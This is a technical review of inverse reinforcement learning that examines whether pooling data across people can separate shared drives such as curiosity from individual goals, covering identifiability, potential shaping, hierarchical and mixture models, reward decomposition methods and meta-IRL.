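# Population priors for separating shared human drives from individual goals in inverse reinforcement learning

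## What has to be separated, and what behaviour reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for each thing the agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL infers the reward from the behaviour. Kalman asked in 1964 whether watching an optimal controller is enough to recover the costs it minimises, and economists took up a version of the question in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The economists' version is now called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have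 converged on very similar mathematics. The largest real-world application they know of fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, to learn how travellers weigh traffic and distance against factors such as hills and scenery.

When the agents are people, the reward usually combines drives that most people share with goals specific to the individual. A person at work may enjoy finding things out or want the approval of colleagues, as may nearly everyone else, but also has their own quota to meet this month. Some IRL methods pool data from many people, assume that everyone shares certain drives but has different goals, and aim to estimate the shared part separately. Whether they can do this depends on what behaviour reveals about the reward.

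### A preference of 3

In a hypothetical workplace, people repeatedly choose between an option they know well and one they have never tried, such as a new supplier. On average they prefer the untried option by 3 in log-odds, which is odds of e³, about 20 to 1, or a probability of 0.953.

Curiosity would explain this. People value new information, and these people would look for it in any job. But perhaps the job gives a bonus for each new supplier, and the same people would stay with the familiar one if the bonus ended. A mixture also fits, with 2 of the 3 coming from curiosity and 1 from the bonus.

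Write R_i for person i's total reward, D for the shared drive and G_i for that person's individual goal. The assumption behind the pooling methods is then

R_i = D + G_i

and the question in the example is how much of the 3 belongs to D. Designers of artificial agents use much the same sum. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extrinsic reward, which covers goals that supervisors or employers set, and an intrinsic one for an innate motivation to explore, and it gives a weighted sum of the two as a common way to combine them. A designer who writes both terms and picks the weight has nothing to recover. An observer of human beings sees only what the sum produces.

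The psychological definition of the drive does not help that observer much, because it depends on why someone acts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the definition from self-determination theory, which says a person is intrinsically motivated when they do something "for its inherent satisfactions" and not for a separable consequence. If two colleagues both pick the new supplier, one for fun and one for the bonus, only the first is intrinsically motivated, but their records look the same.

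### From reward to behaviour

To determine what can be inferred from a record of choices, IRL needs a model of how reward affects action. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, probabilities P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

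A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest long-run value. That model suits human data badly, since people in the same situation do different things, and it also wastes information: from someone who always picks the best option an observer learns which option is best and nothing about by how much. Most current work therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, in which better actions are more likely and every action has some chance:

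π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then continuing in the same soft-optimal way, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The first line is a softmax, the usual way of turning values into probabilities. Economists derive it by assuming that people always choose the best option but have momentary tastes the observer can't see. Machine-learning researchers derive it by giving the agent a bonus for randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that under matching normalisations the two sets of assumptions give the same policy for the same reward, so an observer can't distinguish them using records of states and actions.

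Dividing one softmax probability by another and taking logs gives

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Log-odds are differences in long-run value. The 3 in the workplace is therefore a difference in Q, and it equals a difference in immediate reward only if the choice does not affect what comes later. It is also measured relative to the amount of randomness in choice. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that data of this kind cannot separate that randomness from the scale of the reward, so someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks like someone with weak preferences who chooses with care. The formulas above follow the usual convention and set the randomness to 1.

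### Too little data, or the wrong kind

There are two ways of not knowing how much of the 3 is curiosity, and pooling bears on them very differently.

One problem is a poor estimate from too little data. Suppose a worker's true preference against the familiar option is 3 in log-odds, and the observer sees twenty choices. On average, the worker will choose the familiar option about once. In roughly 38% of such samples the worker will never choose it, and the raw estimate of the log-odds is then infinite. With two thousand choices, the standard error falls to about 0.1. More data solves this problem, and data from similar people can make up for what is missing from one person's record.

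The other is to ask for something the data do not contain. The worker picks the unexplored option with probability 0.953 whether D contributes 3 and G_i contributes 0 or the reverse, on this choice and on every later one. Any record of choices is therefore equally probable under both accounts, and no number of observations can favour either. A quantity is identified when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The division of the 3 between D and G_i is so far unidentified.

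*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) puts this in general form by treating a data source as a function from a reward to what an observer would see in the limit of infinite data. Rewards that produce the same observations form a group, and a learning algorithm can at best find the group that contains the true reward. The remaining ambiguity does no harm if every reward in the group leads to the same answer to the question at hand. For example, a manager could forecast next month's choices under the same bonus scheme without knowing which reward in the group is the true one, but could not work out how curious the staff are, because the rewards in the group differ on that.

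### What one person's record leaves open

Behaviour does not uniquely determine R_i, let alone how to split it. This holds even if the observer has an endless record of one worker in one environment and knows P, γ and the policy exactly.

The classic result is that of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, which they call a potential, and change the reward to

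R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

(The original has the opposite signs, which makes no difference when Φ is arbitrary.) At each step, the agent gains the Φ of its current state and loses the discounted Φ of the next state. Along any path, each loss cancels the next gain, leaving only the Φ of the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so this change to the reward, called potential shaping, leaves its best behaviour the same. Ng and his co-authors also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour unless one assumes more about the environment.

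Kang gives a short proof that shaping leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged. Shaping raises Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action available in s, and the increase cancels because the softmax depends only on differences between actions. Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to general state and action spaces, where two such rewards can otherwise differ only on events that never happen.

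Cao and colleagues turn the ambiguity into a recipe. Take the observed policy, make up any function v over the states, and set

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal and v is the value function. So we can't tell from the policy how good it is to be in any state. We can check this by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k numbers, while a policy has only n × (k − 1) free ones because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The difference is n, one unknown for each state.

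A two-state version of the workplace illustrates this. In the state *fresh*, there is an option the worker has not tried, and they take it with probability 0.953. Trying it moves them to the state *informed*, while the familiar option leaves them in *fresh*. In *informed*, they choose each option with probability 0.5, and after either choice something new turns up and they return to *fresh*. The table gives the rewards that the recipe produces with γ = 0.9 for two choices of v, both with v(fresh) = 0.

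| State and action | Probability | Reward if v(informed) = 0 | Reward if v(informed) = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh, unexplored option | 0.953 | −0.05 | −3.05 |
| fresh, familiar option | 0.047 | −3.05 | −3.05 |
| informed, either option | 0.5 each | −0.69 | 2.64 |

With v equal to zero everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. Trying the new option then gives 3 more immediate reward than choosing the familiar one, as it would if the worker were curious. In the last column, exploring gives no extra immediate reward. The worker explores to become informed, which is worth 3.33, or 3 after discounting (0.9 × 3.33), as it would be in a job that rewards knowledge. Both rewards generate exactly the same behaviour.

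The negative numbers in the last column have no significance. Setting v to the same value c in both states adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, so adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping. Adding 3.05 throughout turns the column into 0, 0 and 5.69. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that the constant is harmless only where the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the worker could go home as soon as the task was done, an extra 3.05 for every step would be a reason to work more slowly.

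Econometricians usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one reference action in every state. Suppose the familiar option is worth 0 in both *fresh* and *informed*. The recipe then has a single solution, in which exploring is worth 5.12. Under this convention, *informed* is a slightly worse state to be in because the agent spends a step there waiting for the next new thing. The reward for exploring has to make up for that, so it is higher than 3. The same record has now yielded exploration premiums of 3, 0 and 5.12.

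Opinions differ on how much such a convention assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation and not a restriction, since it rules out no pattern of behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong value gives wrong rewards behind a perfect fit. Both statements are true, but for the present problem the second matters more, because someone who wants to measure curiosity is asking for the reward itself. The fit also stops being reassuring once circumstances change. If management rearranged the work so that trying a new option no longer led to *informed* and left the worker in *fresh*, the reward in the third column would still predict a preference of 3, and the one in the last column would predict none. (That is also why observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can narrow the possibilities, a remedy that *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) still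 lists among the ways out.)

All this assumes that the observer's model of the environment is correct. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when the model leaves out part of the state, the learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints as well as preferences. If the staff try the new supplier because they believe their manager checks who has tried it, a model that omits the manager will attribute their choice to a taste for novelty.

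### What a hierarchical model adds

Even if some convention or experiment fixed R_i for every worker, the split between D and G_i would remain undetermined, because adding any function to D and subtracting it from every G_i leaves each R_i unchanged. Methods that pool data across workers must therefore determine the split from something other than the R_i, and the usual candidate is the population.

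Pooling means estimating many people's rewards together, so that each person's data inform the estimates for the others. The standard tool is a hierarchical model, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out for IRL in a general form. It covers one person doing several tasks as well as several people doing the same task. In outline:

η : the hyperprior, which the modeller chooses

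ψ ~ η : the population distribution of rewards, unknown

R_i ~ ψ : the reward of person i, unknown

Each R_i produces a policy, for instance through the softmax, and the policy produces the choices the observer sees. The population distribution describes the typical reward and how much individuals vary around it. The hyperprior expresses which population distributions the modeller considers plausible before seeing data. Inference starts from the choices, which together sharpen the estimate of ψ, and this in turn informs the estimate of each person's reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same construction as a generalisation of Bayesian IRL, with a hyperprior placed over the priors. A modeller who would rather not average over many possible ψ can use the single best-fitting one, chosen by a method such as maximum likelihood. This shortcut is called empirical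 Bayes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf keep the full distribution over ψ.

Suppose the data have already established that preferences for the unexplored option, measured in log-odds, are normally distributed across the staff with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. One worker picks the unexplored option in 16 of 20 choices. Those choices alone give an estimate of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.56. Averaging this estimate with the population mean, each weighted by its precision, gives about 2.28. If the worker had made 2,000 choices in the same proportion, the result would be 1.41, and the population would hardly matter. If the population distribution is right, the pooled estimate is better on average and requires no extra observation of that worker. This is the remedy for poor estimates described earlier, and nobody in this literature disputes that it can work.

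However, the three lines describe total rewards, and neither D nor G_i appears in them. To get a shared drive out of the model, the modeller has to say which feature of ψ is the drive, and the obvious choice is the average. In the workplace example the average is 3. If all staff are eligible for the same bonus, that average includes the bonus as well as any curiosity they share. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say that the only known quantities in their model are the demonstrations and the hyperprior, "which we select ourselves". They nevertheless name the analysis of intrinsic motivations in behavioural experiments as one possible application. That use requires the population distribution to separate shared drives from individual goals as well as make estimates steadier, and opinions on it divide into four main positions.

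1. Pooling recovers the shared part, because with enough people whatever recurs in all of them shows up as the drive and whatever varies shows up as their goals.
2. Pooling returns the modeller's assumptions, because choices leave the split open however many people make them, and the hyperprior or the form of the model then decides it.
3. Varied tasks and situations recover the shared part, because a drive goes with people from one job, environment or partner to the next while the goals change.
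4. Psychology must supply the form of the drive, for instance a specific rule for how much a piece of new information is worth, before choice data can say how strong it is.

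## Hierarchical models that estimate a shared reward and individual rewards

Pooling data across people can help because their goals vary. If a hundred people with different aims all prefer the untried option, that preference probably does not come from their individual aims. Suppose curiosity adds D = 2 to every worker's log-odds of choosing the untried option, while individual goals add an amount that varies across workers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Even a perfect measurement of one worker's total preference would typically miss D by about 1, so more data on that worker would not help. The average over 100 workers would miss it by about 0.1, and over 10,000 workers by about 0.01. This improvement depends on individual goals averaging to zero across the population.

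Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, apply this reasoning to people who do the same task in different styles. Tennis players all want to win, but one rushes the net and another waits for mistakes. Someone who watches only the first player will struggle to distinguish wanting to win from liking volleys. Watching both helps because they share the goal of winning but play differently. Demonstrations in several styles should reveal more about the shared task than the same number in a single style.

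The other reason to pool data across people is that each person may provide little of it, which Choi and Kim (2012) cite as a motivation for their method in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*. This is still a problem in robotics. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), each user labels only a few noisy clips of robot behaviour, too few to support a stable reward model per user. The paper therefore trains one network on all users' clips to extract useful features, then fits a reward on those features for each cluster of similar users.

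Borrowing strength in this way requires only that people resemble one another. The earliest hierarchical models of IRL had no separate term for what people have in common, so they could not isolate it.

### A population of rewards

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf specify the three-level model (hyperprior, population distribution, individual rewards) in two ways. One is a joint prior on rewards and policies. It draws each person's reward from the population distribution and their consistency of choice, c, from a Gamma distribution. The person's policy is the softmax introduced earlier, with c Q\*(s,a) in place of Q(s,a), where Q\* is the value of an action if the person acts optimally afterwards. Choices are nearly random when c is near zero, and the person almost always takes the best action when c is large.

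Changing c can have the same effect as changing the scale of the reward, so the model has to fix that scale. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do this by requiring each person's rewards for the states to be non-negative and sum to 1. They give these rewards a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over sets of numbers that meet those conditions. With three states and Dirichlet parameters (2, 1, 7), the average rewards across people are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the third reward has a standard deviation of 0.14. Parameters of (20, 10, 70) give the same averages but reduce that standard deviation to 0.05.

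The budget makes a shared drive harder to identify. Suppose a drive makes one state worth 1 to everyone, and personal goals make another state worth 1 to Ann and 4 to Ben. The drive is equally strong in both people, but it takes half of Ann's budget and a fifth of Ben's. Recovering the equal strength requires multiplying each share by the person's c, which would be 2 for Ann and 5 for Ben, but the model treats c as a measure of consistency.

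The simplest algorithm for fitting the model is brute force:

1. Draw a population distribution from the hyperprior.
2. Draw a reward and a value of c for each person.
3. Work out each person's softmax policy.
4. Compute the probability of each person's recorded choices under that policy, and multiply these probabilities together.
5. Repeat K times, then average the draws, weighting each by its product from step 4.

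Multiplying the likelihoods of everyone's records can waste most of the draws. If there are twenty people and one draw makes each person's record half as likely as another draw does, the first draw gets about a millionth of the second's weight, so a few draws can dominate the average. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also use Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which starts from one guess and repeatedly proposes changes, tending to keep those that fit better.

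They also called the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their alternative is a prior on how close to optimal the behaviour is. For every ε, the modeller specifies the probability that the value of the person's policy is within ε of the best achievable value. The algorithm infers which policies the person may be following directly from their choices, and samples K of these. For each sampled policy and each candidate reward, it then computes the loss, which is the most value that someone with that reward could lose, from any starting state, by following that policy. A reward becomes more probable if the observed behaviour is nearly optimal under it.

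Suppose one policy has three candidate rewards with equal prior probability and losses of 0, 1 and 3, and the prior on ε is exponential with rate 1. When ε is below 1 (probability 0.63), only the first candidate qualifies. When ε is between 1 and 3 (probability 0.32), the first two split the probability equally, and above 3 all three do. The final probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and just under 0.02. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping always have the same loss, so their relative probability remains the one the modeller chose in the prior.

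Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the computational error when the set of candidate rewards is finite and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The expected error in the value function is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 sampled policies, the bound is 0.70, on a scale where values run up to 20. It covers the error from sampling too few policies but does not account for errors in the candidates or the prior.

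Their experiments all use simulated agents. On a chain of five states with γ = 0.95, they compared the algorithms with an imitator that copies the observed behaviour. With plenty of data, the optimality prior consistently outperformed the imitator, while brute-force sampling from the softmax model converged slowly. With ten demonstrations in total, spread over one, two, five or ten tasks, the softmax model's advantage over the imitator grew with the number of tasks. They also tested randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task and c between 2 and 8. Over 100 runs, the hierarchical model lost less value than a model that assumed one common reward, and the difference grew as tasks were added.

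This is good evidence for borrowing strength, although the setting was favourable because the simulated rewards came from Dirichlet distributions, as the model assumes. The evidence that the method is useful for studying intrinsic motivation is much weaker. Every comparison scored the policies derived from the individual rewards, and none checked whether the population distribution revealed a component common to all of them. The related paper *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also infers policies first and rewards afterwards, but uses a separate term for regard for others, with a prior independent of the intrinsic rewards.

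### Sorting people into types

Some populations contain distinct types of people with different goals. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) models such a population as a mixture of K types, where everyone of the same type has the same reward. The paper's motivating example is a railway station, where travellers buy tickets and go to their trains, while people meeting a passenger wait where they can be seen.

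Each person's type is unknown, so the algorithm alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM). It first uses a provisional reward for each type to compute the probability that each trajectory came from that type. It then re-estimates the rewards by IRL, weighting each trajectory by those probabilities. For example, if two types are equally common and a trajectory has probability 0.02 under the first and 0.005 under the second, it gets a weight of 0.8 in estimating the first type's reward and 0.2 in estimating the second's. The two steps repeat for a set number of rounds.

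Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on a five-by-five grid with puddles, using five trajectories from an expert who walked around the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. When allowed five types, the algorithm produced two distinct policies and three copies, and split the ambiguous trajectories between types. In a driving simulator, a human subject imitated four kinds of driver, from one who avoided every collision to one who hit every car and did not mind leaving the road. The algorithm learned better from a new drive when it clustered the earlier drives than when it used the new drive alone or treated all the drives as coming from one driver.

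Choi and Kim removed the need to choose the number of types. Their prior, a Dirichlet process, assigns a trajectory to an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or to a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. If six of nine other trajectories are in one cluster and three in another, and α is 1, the prior probabilities for the tenth are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each cluster's reward explains the trajectory.

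Choi and Kim simulated three highway drivers, with three trajectories each, and measured how much value a driver would lose by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. Inferring a reward from each trajectory separately gave a loss of 0.52, and the Dirichlet process reduced it to about 0.35. EM limited to six types did worse than separate inference, with a loss of 0.89. When EM was limited to three types, the true number, its loss rose to 4.53 because it settled on bad groupings. In a grid-world test with very few trajectories, where pooling is most attractive, neither clustering method did much better than separate inference because the data were too sparse to show which trajectories belonged together.

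Later papers build on both approaches. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, report that a Dirichlet-process sampler perfectly recovered two planted types on a ten-by-ten grid, scoring 1.000 on an index of agreement with the true grouping. Their single-reward baseline scored 0.000, as does any method that puts everyone in one group. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) adapts EM clustering to tutoring systems and healthcare, where records have hundreds of continuous features, which the original method cannot handle.

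None of these models estimates a shared drive. Each type has its own complete reward, and anything the types have in common appears separately in each. In their last experiment, for example, Choi and Kim recorded four players of a *Mario Bros* game: an all-round expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and a player who hurried through. The algorithm found five clusters and put one of the coin collector's runs with the expert's. The rewards matched the playing styles, and the coin collector's had a weight of +1.00 on coins and −0.81 on killing enemies. Choi and Kim say that all four players were also trying to reach the end of the level. That aim was one of eight features in the reward, so each cluster had its own estimate of how much it mattered, and the expert's runs did not improve the coin collector's estimate.

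An analyst could try to extract the shared part, D, after fitting a mixture model. Suppose the model finds that half of a workforce prefers the untried option by 2 and the other half by 4. If D is the average preference, it is 3 and the individual goals are −1 and +1. If D is the minimum, it is 2 and the goals are 0 and +2. The model fits equally well either way, because it estimates only each group's total preference.

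### A term for what people share

Chen and colleagues build the choice into the model. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), gives each strategy i the reward

R_i = R_0 + α_i S_i

R_0 is common to all strategies, S_i is specific to strategy i, and α_i is a weight the modeller sets. In the notation used so far, R_0 corresponds to D and α_i S_i to G_i. The algebra is the same, but MSRD is for people who share a goal and differ in their personal inclinations, whereas the search for shared curiosity concerns people who share an inclination and differ in their goals.

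Neural networks represent R_0 and each S_i, and they learn through a contest that Chen and colleagues take from an earlier method, adversarial IRL. For each strategy, a policy π_i tries to imitate the demonstrators while a classifier tries to tell its actions from theirs. The classifier's probability that an action came from a demonstrator is

q(s,a) = exp R_i(s,a) / [exp R_i(s,a) + π_i(a|s)]

So the only way to improve the classifier is to improve the reward. In the workplace example, the rewards were −0.05 for the untried option and −3.05 for the familiar one. If the imitator still picks each option half the time, q is 0.66 for the untried option and 0.09 for the familiar one. The imitator looks more human when it picks the untried option, so it picks that option more often. Once it does so with probability 0.953, q is 0.5 for both options and neither side can improve. At that point the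 reward is the logarithm of the policy, which is one of the many rewards that explain the same behaviour, so the contest does not by itself remove the ambiguity in R_i.

Nor does it divide R_i into its parts, since q depends only on their sum. For that, Chen and colleagues add a penalty. The networks for R_0 and S_i are trained to maximise

Σ_i { E_demo[log q] + E_π[log(1 − q)] − α_i E‖S_i(s,a)‖ }

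where the first average is over the demonstrators' actions and the second over the imitator's. The last term charges for everything stored in a strategy reward. Anything that helps to explain every strategy is cheaper to store once in R_0, and S_i keeps what is left. The penalty is also what makes the split unique. Chen and colleagues justify it with an assumption about the demonstrators, that experts put completing the task ahead of following a particular style.

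They tested MSRD on two simulated control problems, balancing a pendulum on a cart and moving a one-legged robot called a hopper forward. The table gives correlations between learned and true rewards. The baseline is adversarial IRL without the split. For the strategy rewards, they trained the baseline on each strategy separately.

| Problem | Reward | MSRD | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Task | 0.998 | 0.51 |
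| Hopper | Task | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Pendulum | Strategy, mean of 20 | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Hopper | Strategy, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Hopper | Strategy, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The task result for the pendulum is striking. The baseline has only one reward, which mixed the task with the habits of particular strategies. The strategy result is weaker. The difference over the 20 strategies has a one-tailed p-value of 0.043, which would be about 0.086 on a two-tailed test. In a separate check, the matching strategy scored highest under 16 of the 20 strategy rewards, far more than expected by chance.

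But the demonstrators in these tests were programs that Chen and colleagues built to fit the equation. They trained each one to maximise the task reward plus a bonus for behaving recognisably differently from the others, so the true rewards were sums of a shared part and an individual part. The tests therefore show that MSRD can find such a split when there is one, but not whether human rewards split this way. The mix of strategies also helped, because some pendulum strategies leaned left and others right, and these habits partly cancel when pooled. If all 20 had leaned left, the penalty would have favoured storing the lean in R_0, as part of the task.

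Chen and colleagues then used human demonstrations. Ten students guided a robot arm by hand through three table-tennis strokes (push, slice and topspin), each on the forehand and the backhand, with three recordings per combination. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot could hit 83% of the balls fed to it, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. Because there was no true reward for comparison, the researchers altered the recordings so that the ball appeared to miss. The learned task reward fell from an average of 1.476 to 1.284, which suggests that R_0 captured something about returning the ball.

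This is a limited test of separating people's motives. The strokes were assigned, so the individual term describes an instruction rather than a personal preference. The researchers also kept only recordings in which the student returned the ball and followed the assigned stroke closely, which is partly why success recurred throughout the data.

### Newer models and harder tests

MSRD requires a label for the strategy each demonstration follows. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2022) calls this a strong assumption. FLAIR, a successor from the same research group, removes the requirement (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, 2022). It takes demonstrations one at a time, first tries to reproduce each by blending policies it already has, and creates a new strategy only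 if the blend fits poorly. FLAIR keeps MSRD's shared reward and penalty, and adds a training signal that makes each strategy reward respond in proportion to how much of that strategy a demonstration contains.

FLAIR's shared reward had a correlation of 0.953 with the true task reward on the pendulum, but only 0.614 on a simulated lunar lander and 0.582 on a two-legged walker. In the same experiments, MSRD's policies earned slightly more task reward than the unsplit baseline's on the pendulum (−166 against −173, where higher is better), but less on the lander (−9,895 against −7,418) and much less on the walker (−74,166 against −30,637). These figures measure the policies and not the shared reward itself, but an explicit shared term evidently does not guarantee better results, even with simulated demonstrators trained on both a task reward and a diversity reward. The FLAIR paper also warns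 that the estimate of the task reward will be biased if the first demonstrators are too alike, as when they all lean left.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) applies the additive form to stated preferences, where people compare two options, in this case responses from language models, and the observer does not have to model a sequence of actions. The paper describes each response by a list of numbers and scores it with a small set of basis rewards. User u weights these rewards by w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is that user's deviation. Penalties discourage large values of both w̄ and δ_u.

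The method worked on artificial data with 60 planted personalities. In one run, a user's own reward predicted 91% of held-out choices, against 52% for a single reward fitted to everyone. On real data, the individual part made no measurable difference. For 200 users in the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the full model beat a standard reward model by 3 percentage points, but setting every δ_u to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Removing the penalty on δ_u made no difference either, so the penalty does not explain the missing effect. For users outside the training set, the population reward again did about 3 points better than the standard model, and adjusting it on five of a new user's comparisons made it about 1 point worse.

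Pooling helped predict new people's choices, but it is less certain that all these people share w̄. Weights that predict the average choice could reflect a value everyone holds, or one that most people hold strongly and some don't hold at all. Eldagla and colleagues also accept that individual preferences may exist but be too weak for their method to detect, or may take a different form. For example, people may differ in patience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) assumes that everyone has the same reward and that people differ only in how heavily they discount the future. An additive model fitted to such a group would have to represent differences in patience as differences in goals.

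Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each user's reward is the sum of a shared term and a personal one. They acknowledge that this decomposition is "not unique" and resolve the ambiguity by defining the shared term as safety. It subtracts a large amount K for any unsafe action and is otherwise zero. If no personal reward exceeds m in size on any step, a safe trajectory of L steps is worth at least −Lm to any user, and an unsafe one at most Lm − K. When K is greater than 2Lm, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward fitted to unlimited pooled comparisons will then also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, so a shared concern strong enough to override everyone's goals does show up in the pooled reward.

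The pooled reward reflects personal goals too. Lin and Brown also prove that if one kind of user supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the pooled reward ranks all trajectories exactly as that user would. The required share depends on how many other trajectories that user ranks between the ones people disagree about. With ten trajectories, it is 90% if some disputed pair are neighbours in that user's ranking, and 64% if at least four others always lie between them. In simulations where the majority contributed ten times as much data as the rest, the learned reward ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also overvalued the majority's own goal, such as standing still instead of running.

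Lin and Brown conclude that the shared reward and the task-specific reward are hard to disentangle, and their method doesn't require separating them. Their system learns skills from the crowd's preferences, and these skills are all reasonably safe because the crowd preferred safe behaviour. For a new task, it learns which skills to combine using only that task's reward. Its behaviour on the new task is therefore also reasonably safe, although it never estimates the shared reward.

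## Priors learned across many tasks and people

In hierarchical models, the modeller picks a Dirichlet distribution, a number of types or a penalty on individual rewards before seeing any data. A second argument for pooling is that an algorithm can instead learn what rewards tend to look like from demonstrations of many earlier tasks or records of many earlier people. It can then infer a new reward from very few demonstrations. Researchers call this meta-IRL.

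*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot in a house. Its destination changes from task to task, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. This is close to R_i = D + G_i, where D is the part that stays constant. If an algorithm could learn D from examples, researchers would not have to assume it.

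### Learning where to start

MandRIL, a method from Xu and colleagues, represents the reward function as a neural network that takes in images and outputs rewards. It seeks parameters θ from which the network can adapt quickly to a new task. Like most IRL methods, it assumes an approximately rational demonstrator, who takes each path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The loss L is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. Its gradient depends on the difference between how often the demonstrator visits each state and how often a soft-optimal agent would visit it under the current reward. A step down the gradient raises the reward in states that the demonstrator visits more often than the agent would.

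Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a task and split its demonstrations into two groups.
2. Starting from θ, take one gradient step on the first group: φ = θ − α∇L_first(θ).
3. Compute the loss of the adapted network on the second group, L_second(φ).
4. After a batch of tasks, change θ to reduce the sum of these losses.

The last step distinguishes this method from ordinary training because it scores θ by how well the network does after adapting. A θ that explains no task well can still score well if one gradient step from it leads to a good reward function for each task. To update θ, the algorithm has to differentiate through that gradient step, including the calculation of the soft-optimal policy. For a new task, it starts from θ and takes gradient steps on the few demonstrations available. Xu and colleagues found that up to 20 steps helped at this stage, even when they had trained with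 one.

The first test of MandRIL was a map game. Each map has three objects from a set of 100, which gives 161,700 possible tasks. One object is the goal and the other two are obstacles, and the demonstrator prefers to walk on dirt rather than grass. The algorithm gets demonstrations on one map and has to produce a reward that works on another, where the same objects are in different places, so memorising the route does not help. With only a few demonstrations, MandRIL lost less value than any alternative, even with objects that did not appear in training. Learning each reward from scratch matched it at about 20 demonstrations.

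The harder test used first-person images from simulated houses. In some tasks the agent had to navigate to an object or room, and in others it had to pick something up and take it elsewhere. The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in new houses. The table gives success rates in per cent with five demonstrations per task.

| Starting network | Carry, same houses | Navigate, same houses | Carry, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
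|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL, adapted | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| Random, adapted | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Trained on all tasks at once, adapted | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL, before adapting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

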